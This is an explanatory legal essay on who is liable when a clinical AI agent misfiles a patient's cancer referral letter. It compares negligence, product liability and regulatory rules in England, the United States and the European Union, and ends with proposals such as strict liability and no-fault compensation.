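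The practice owes a duty of care to every patient on its list, so duty is easy to prove against it. Courts judge the standard of care by comparing a professional with a responsible body of others in the same profession. Mondaq's *AI Liability* reports the taskforce's view that a professional is likely to fall short by using an untested system without checking it or by leaving out human oversight. The practice group nominally had oversight, but expert witnesses would have to say whether a reasonable practice would leave its second-look queue unstaffed all weekend and then give a clerk 60 summaries to approve at once.

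The court asks what a reasonable practice would have done in the circumstances, so the group can't excuse an unstaffed queue by showing that its agent misses fewer urgent letters than clerks used to. That record does help to justify buying the agent. The same standard may come to require professionals to use AI. The taskforce thinks a professional could be negligent for failing to use it where a competent colleague would have.

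The woman's claim is most likely to fail on causation. She can easily show that the mistake delayed her referral, but she must also show that the delay made her illness or treatment worse. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the resulting nine-month delay in treatment cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, awarded him nothing for the lost chance, because even prompt treatment would probably not have cured him.

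If prompt treatment would have given the woman a 70% chance of a cure, and the delay reduced it to 40%, she could argue that the delay had probably prevented a cure. If the chances were 45% and 30%, she would get nothing for the lost cure, but she could still claim for consequences she can prove, such as a larger operation. Seven weeks is much shorter than nine months, so the medical evidence may show that the delay made no difference.

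English law relaxes the test of causation when several breaches of duty contribute to one harm and none of them was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Mishcon de Reya notes that the taskforce sees no reason to exclude AI from this rule. The rule would probably not help the woman much, because it doesn't treat a lost chance as a proven injury.

### The clerk, the doctors and the practice

A practice can be liable for a mistake by a non-clinical clerk. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable for the misleading information.

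The woman could sue the clerk personally, but she would normally sue the practice. An employer must pay for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the rule also applies when the employee was using AI. The practice might argue that the clerk did as well as anyone could with 60 documents and a few minutes. This would protect the clerk, but it would also suggest that the practice had organised the work badly. In England a state scheme has covered clinical negligence claims against NHS general practices since 2019, so the practice would not usually pay the damages itself.

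The duty doctor never received the letter, so the woman has no obvious claim against her. The doctors who set the 2% threshold are more exposed to a claim. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to record why they used an AI tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. That advice suits a doctor who consults a tool about a particular patient. Nobody chooses to use the group's agent on a particular letter, so the best evidence for those who set the threshold would be a record of how they tested it.

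If the agent had auto-filed the letter, there would be no careless clerk, and the practice could not be vicariously liable for the agent because software is not a legal person. The woman could instead claim against the practice by arguing either that it was negligent in letting the agent file such letters, or that it broke a non-delegable duty, meaning one that an organisation still owes after handing the work to someone else.

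Hospitals owe their patients such a duty. The taskforce therefore concludes that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's AI diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps, according to Mondaq. A trust could contest this prediction by arguing that the patient must still show that some person was careless, because the older cases made organisations answer for a contractor's carelessness. It is also uncertain how far the duty extends to general practices. In 2022 the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a dental practice owed this duty to NHS patients treated by self-employed dentists, which makes it more likely that a general practice owes it too.

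The hospital that sent the letter might also be liable to the woman. It found the shadow and put its request in the last paragraph of a letter about a knee. It is liable if a responsible hospital would have made the referral itself or marked the request as urgent.

### The vendor and the model developer

It is uncertain whether a vendor owes the patient a duty of care, because it has no direct relationship with her. The taskforce thinks the developer of a specialised tool may owe one if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and likely to cause harm. The woman could make a fair case on each point, since the summary hid the request and missed cancer referrals cause harm.

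The taskforce thinks a vendor that has previously sent out updates to reduce risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty. It would be odd if a company could change how an agent ranks cancer letters and owe no duty to the patients concerned, though critics could object that the taskforce's view penalises companies for fixing faults.

The woman's experts could run both versions of the agent on her letter and compare the results to show that the update caused the delay. To show carelessness, she would also have to prove that a reasonable vendor would have tested the update better or warned the practice. The vendor would answer that every such system gets some letters wrong, and that the practice chose the threshold and should have retested the agent.

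The developer of the underlying language model is harder to sue. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of a general-purpose model. A developer that advertised its model for sorting clinical letters would find it harder to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable for injuries that their defective products cause, without proof of carelessness. But the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which leaves out much modern software, as Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) explains. The Act probably doesn't cover an agent that the practice uses over the internet.

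That may change, because on 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products however companies supply them. Its *Product liability* page gives 14 January 2027 as the deadline for responses and late 2027 as the date for a final report, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

One proposal would apply when a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of disproving it, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026). If the woman's loss were £300,000 and the vendor accepted the defect, damages would start at £150,000. The proposal would spare her an expensive argument about how the model works, but a vendor with a sound product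 might pay to avoid a trial.

### Contracts that move the loss

A practice that has paid the woman can ask the vendor to contribute. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a court can divide the cost between parties liable for the same damage, but the contract with the vendor may limit what the practice can recover.

Suppose a court would split damages of £300,000 equally between the practice and the vendor, but their contract caps the vendor's liability to the practice at one year's fees of £40,000. If the cap is valid, the practice recovers £40,000 from the vendor instead of £150,000 and bears the other £260,000. A contract may also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. If the practice has indemnified the vendor against claims from patients, it may have to pay the vendor's share too.

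English law doesn't let a business exclude its liability to someone it negligently injures, but it generally lets two businesses agree which of them will bear the cost. Courts can strike down some unreasonable terms in standard contracts, but a small practice group has little bargaining power against a large vendor. The vendor may also be in a weak position, which Mondaq calls the "squeezed middle", because it often can't get the same protection from the model's developer.

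A contract clause saying that "the clinician remains responsible for all decisions" makes some sense for a tool that drafts text for a doctor. But if the agent files letters on its own, a practice that signs the clause would be promising a review that it doesn't carry out.

### British device classes and safety standards

Software with a medical purpose is a medical device under UK rules, and its class depends on its intended purpose and risk. Annie, the tool in the London diabetes case, was registered in Class I, the lowest-risk class, when Nolan reported on it in July 2025. A clinician must review the output of a Class I tool before anyone acts on it or adds it to the record. A tool whose output informs care decisions could need Class IIa registration, which brings stricter controls. Anima, which makes Annie, was then seeking Class IIa registration.

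If the practice group switched on auto-filing in a tool whose registration assumes human review, it would be using the tool outside its intended purpose. That would strengthen the vendor's defence and weaken the group's. But a vendor that had advertised auto-filing would have trouble relying on the small print.

The NHS's clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, don't by themselves entitle a patient to damages, but they can help her prove what a reasonable organisation would have done. If the group never listed "doubtful letter arrives at the weekend" as a hazard, she can cite the omission as evidence of carelessness. If it listed the hazard but left the queue unstaffed, she can use the entry to show that it knew of the danger.

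The device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a national commission in September 2025 to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare during 2026. The recommendations can change a device's class or a patient's rights only if the government or the regulator acts on them.

### American courts and insurers' algorithms

An American patient would have to prove much the same things, usually with a medical expert to explain the standard of care. Employers there are also liable for their staff, and many states hold hospitals directly liable for failing to run safe systems. The main difference for the woman might be causation, because many states would compensate her for a lost chance of cure and England would not. If her full loss were $1 million and her chance of cure fell from 45% to 30%, she would get 15% of the full loss, or $150,000, under a common method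 of calculation.

There are few American precedents on AI in patient care. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha examined court decisions on injuries involving software and found few that concerned AI, so they drew mainly on cases about conventional programs. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app to proceed, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts and didn't involve medical records.

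The best-known American suits about algorithms in healthcare are against insurers. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the insurer used an algorithm, nH Predict, to cut off payment for care after hospital stays. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue, partly because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not decide whether UnitedHealth had broken that promise. Judges also let parts of similar suits against Cigna and Humana proceed in 2025.

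These cases concern refusals to pay, so they offer little guidance on a lost letter, but the contract argument could still apply. If a practice tells patients that "a doctor reads every letter" but an agent files most of them, patients may have a claim based on that promise.

Several states now require a human decision in certain cases. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make an insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates. Neither law clearly covers a practice's incoming post. An organisation could also involve a person without getting a real decision, as the clerk's three seconds per letter show, so the effect of such laws depends largely on how regulators and courts interpret "review".

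### Which software American regulators treat as a device

Under American law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its reading of them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it revised in January. In the text that Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, the software must:

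1. not analyse medical images, signals from test instruments or patterns from monitoring equipment
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a laboratory result or a discharge summary
3. support or give recommendations to a health care professional
4. let that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it

The guidance defines a professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. A clerk usually isn't, so a tool that advises clerks on urgency doesn't clearly qualify for the exclusion. An agent that files a letter by itself makes no recommendation, and nobody can review the basis for its decision in time.

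In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review and people rely more on automation under pressure.

| Software | FDA's view |
|---|---|
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Not a device, if its basis is open to review |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, for a professional to review | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
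| Recommends a care pathway for back pain after an injury | Device |
| Uses a radiologist's findings to advise on transferring a stroke patient | Device |
| Detects possible sepsis in patient data and raises an alarm | Device |

An agent that escalates a letter about a dangerous potassium level looks more like the sepsis alarm than the digoxin warning. The legal position is less clear for a cancer referral because it is less urgent. The vendor could also argue that sorting post is administrative, since American law separately excludes software for a facility's administrative support. That argument is strong for matching letters to patients but weaker for deciding which letters a doctor should see.

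The guidance isn't binding, and Frier Levitt notes that it doesn't directly address many newer tools, including documentation assistants and medical chatbots. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the revision keeps many existing policies, so it did not deregulate the field. The FDA's classification doesn't determine whether a patient receives compensation. If the agent isn't a device, she can still sue for negligence, but she won't have a regulator's file to use as evidence.

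### The proposal to drop AI model cards

Model cards, another source of evidence, may disappear. American rules require vendors of certified health record software to provide these cards, which describe how the developers designed, tested and evaluated an AI tool and how users should use it. The Biden administration introduced the requirement in 2023, according to Healthcare Dive, and it took effect in 2025.

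The federal health IT office, ASTP/ONC, has proposed to remove the model card requirements entirely. The change is one of seven revisions to certification criteria in its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), which would also remove 34 of the 60 criteria. The office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, and regulators say that few clinicians used the cards, according to HealthDay (2026). Public comment closed in February 2026, and the rule was still a proposal in late August. If the office adopts it, the change to the AI criterion would take effect on the date of the final rule, according to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*.

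The American Hospital Association objects to abolishing the card requirement, saying that hospitals need the information to trust AI tools and keep patients safe. The American College of Physicians warned that a lack of clarity could increase liability costs. Low use by clinicians is a weak argument for abolishing the requirement, because a hospital's purchasing team, or later a patient's lawyer, would closely read a card that a busy doctor may never open. Without the requirement, a hospital would have to insist on the same information in its contract.

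### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union will soon make software vendors liable for harm caused by defective products, without proof of carelessness. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product however a company supplies it, including over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). A patient must prove that the product was defective, she suffered damage, and the defect caused it. A contract can't take away her right to claim.

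The hardest part may be showing that the agent was defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The vendor will say that it disclosed an error rate of one urgent letter in 20 and that her letter was one of those errors. She would reply that the update made the agent worse at finding referral requests, but only the vendor holds the test results she needs to prove it.

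Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose the evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must also be able to require the vendor to present that evidence in an understandable form. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* says the Directive allows courts to presume a defect if the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm. Courts can also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

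A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions. They make it easier to prove her case about the software, but she would still need medical evidence that seven weeks made a difference.

Manufacturers have a defence for development risks, which are defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. The vendor would struggle to use it here, because rerunning 200 old urgent letters might well have exposed the fault. Finland excludes this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A manufacturer can normally also argue that a defect arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from an update under its control.

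The Directive is due to cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, though a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. If a practice installed its agent in October 2026, the Directive might therefore apply after a major model update the following January.

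A practice can also become a manufacturer. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control may take on the maker's liability, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*. Connecting the agent to a new tool that orders drugs might count as a substantial modification, though moving a threshold within the vendor's range probably wouldn't. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a European hospital that built its own agent could be liable without proof of fault.

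Member states must write the Directive into national law, and many were late. According to Reed Smith, by August 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Ireland hadn't published a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline, though the responsible department said it would be on time. A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so a patient in a late country might have to rely on older law, which courts interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

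National law still governs claims against the practice itself. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Some national laws already help patients. German courts, for example, presume an error when harm comes from a general treatment risk that the provider could fully control, and a patient might argue that sorting incoming letters falls under this rule.

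### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties but gives patients no right to compensation. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, design the systems for human oversight and monitor them after release. Deployers, such as hospitals or practices, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and report serious incidents.

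These duties start on the same dates as the logging rules, in December 2027 for emergency triage and August 2028 for medical devices. The 2028 date applies to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by an independent body. Under EU device rules, this generally means Class IIa and above. An emergency triage system that is also a Class IIa device appears to fall into both categories, so a cautious hospital would work to the 2027 date.

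The practice group's agent sorts letters and doesn't triage emergency patients, so the 2027 date probably wouldn't apply to it, but the 2028 date would if it counts as a Class IIa device. If a vendor breaks the Act's safety requirements once they apply, a court could presume under the Product Liability Directive that the product is defective. Until then, a patient would have to rely on a breach of other mandatory rules, such as those for medical devices.

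### How the outcomes compare

| Whom the patient sues | England | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice or hospital | Settled: liable for careless staff and systems. Predicted: a hospital is liable for a faulty tool even if it took care | Settled: liable for careless staff. Many states add a duty to run safe systems | National law decides, unless it built or substantially changed the agent |
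| Clerk | Settled: the employer normally pays | Settled: the employer normally pays | National law, under which the employer usually pays |
| Software vendor | Predicted: may owe a duty, but she must prove carelessness | Unsettled: courts disagree on whether software is a product | New and untested: liable without fault for a defective agent |
| Model developer | Predicted: rarely liable for a general-purpose model | Unsettled | New and untested: may be liable if the model is a defective component |

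### Proposals for changing who pays

In *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (2021), Maliha, Gerke and colleagues discuss several alternatives to ordinary negligence claims, including insurance and no-fault compensation. Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small vendor could pay a large claim. Insurers might also reward safety by charging less to a practice that retests its agent after every update. But insurers need records of past losses to set fair prices, and they have few for agents that file clinical letters. Some may prefer not to offer cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies, although medical malpractice cover is separate.

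A more radical proposal is strict liability for the organisation, which would make the practice pay for every injury its agent causes, even if nobody was careless. The woman would no longer have to establish whether the vendor, the doctors, the manager or the clerk was careless, and the practice could recover what it paid from the vendor. Abraham and Weiler argued for an earlier version of the idea in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1994, proposing that hospitals, rather than individual doctors, be liable for malpractice.

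The main objection to strict liability for AI alone is that it could discourage practices from using a safer system. Suppose clerks working without the agent miss two urgent letters a day, and the agent misses one. If the practice has to pay for every letter the agent misses, but for the clerks' misses only when someone was careless, going back to clerks may cost it less but harm more patients. Applying strict liability to every missed letter, whether a clerk or the agent filed it, would remove this incentive. It would also raise costs for practices that use no AI, and a small one might not survive a large claim without insurance or a state scheme.

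No-fault schemes pay injured patients from a common fund, whether or not anyone was careless. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett argue in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) that AI strengthens the case for these schemes because it makes fault harder to prove. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974. Its law on treatment injuries covers delayed treatment and failures of the administrative systems that support care, which could include a misfiled letter. In return, New Zealanders largely give up the right to sue for compensation.

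Critics worry that vendors and practices will take less care if a fund pays for their mistakes. A levy that rises with each organisation's record of missed letters would partly address this concern, but organisations might then report fewer of their misses. A fund would also have to decide whether the delay had made the woman's cancer worse. If the doctors couldn't tell, even a no-fault scheme might pay her nothing.
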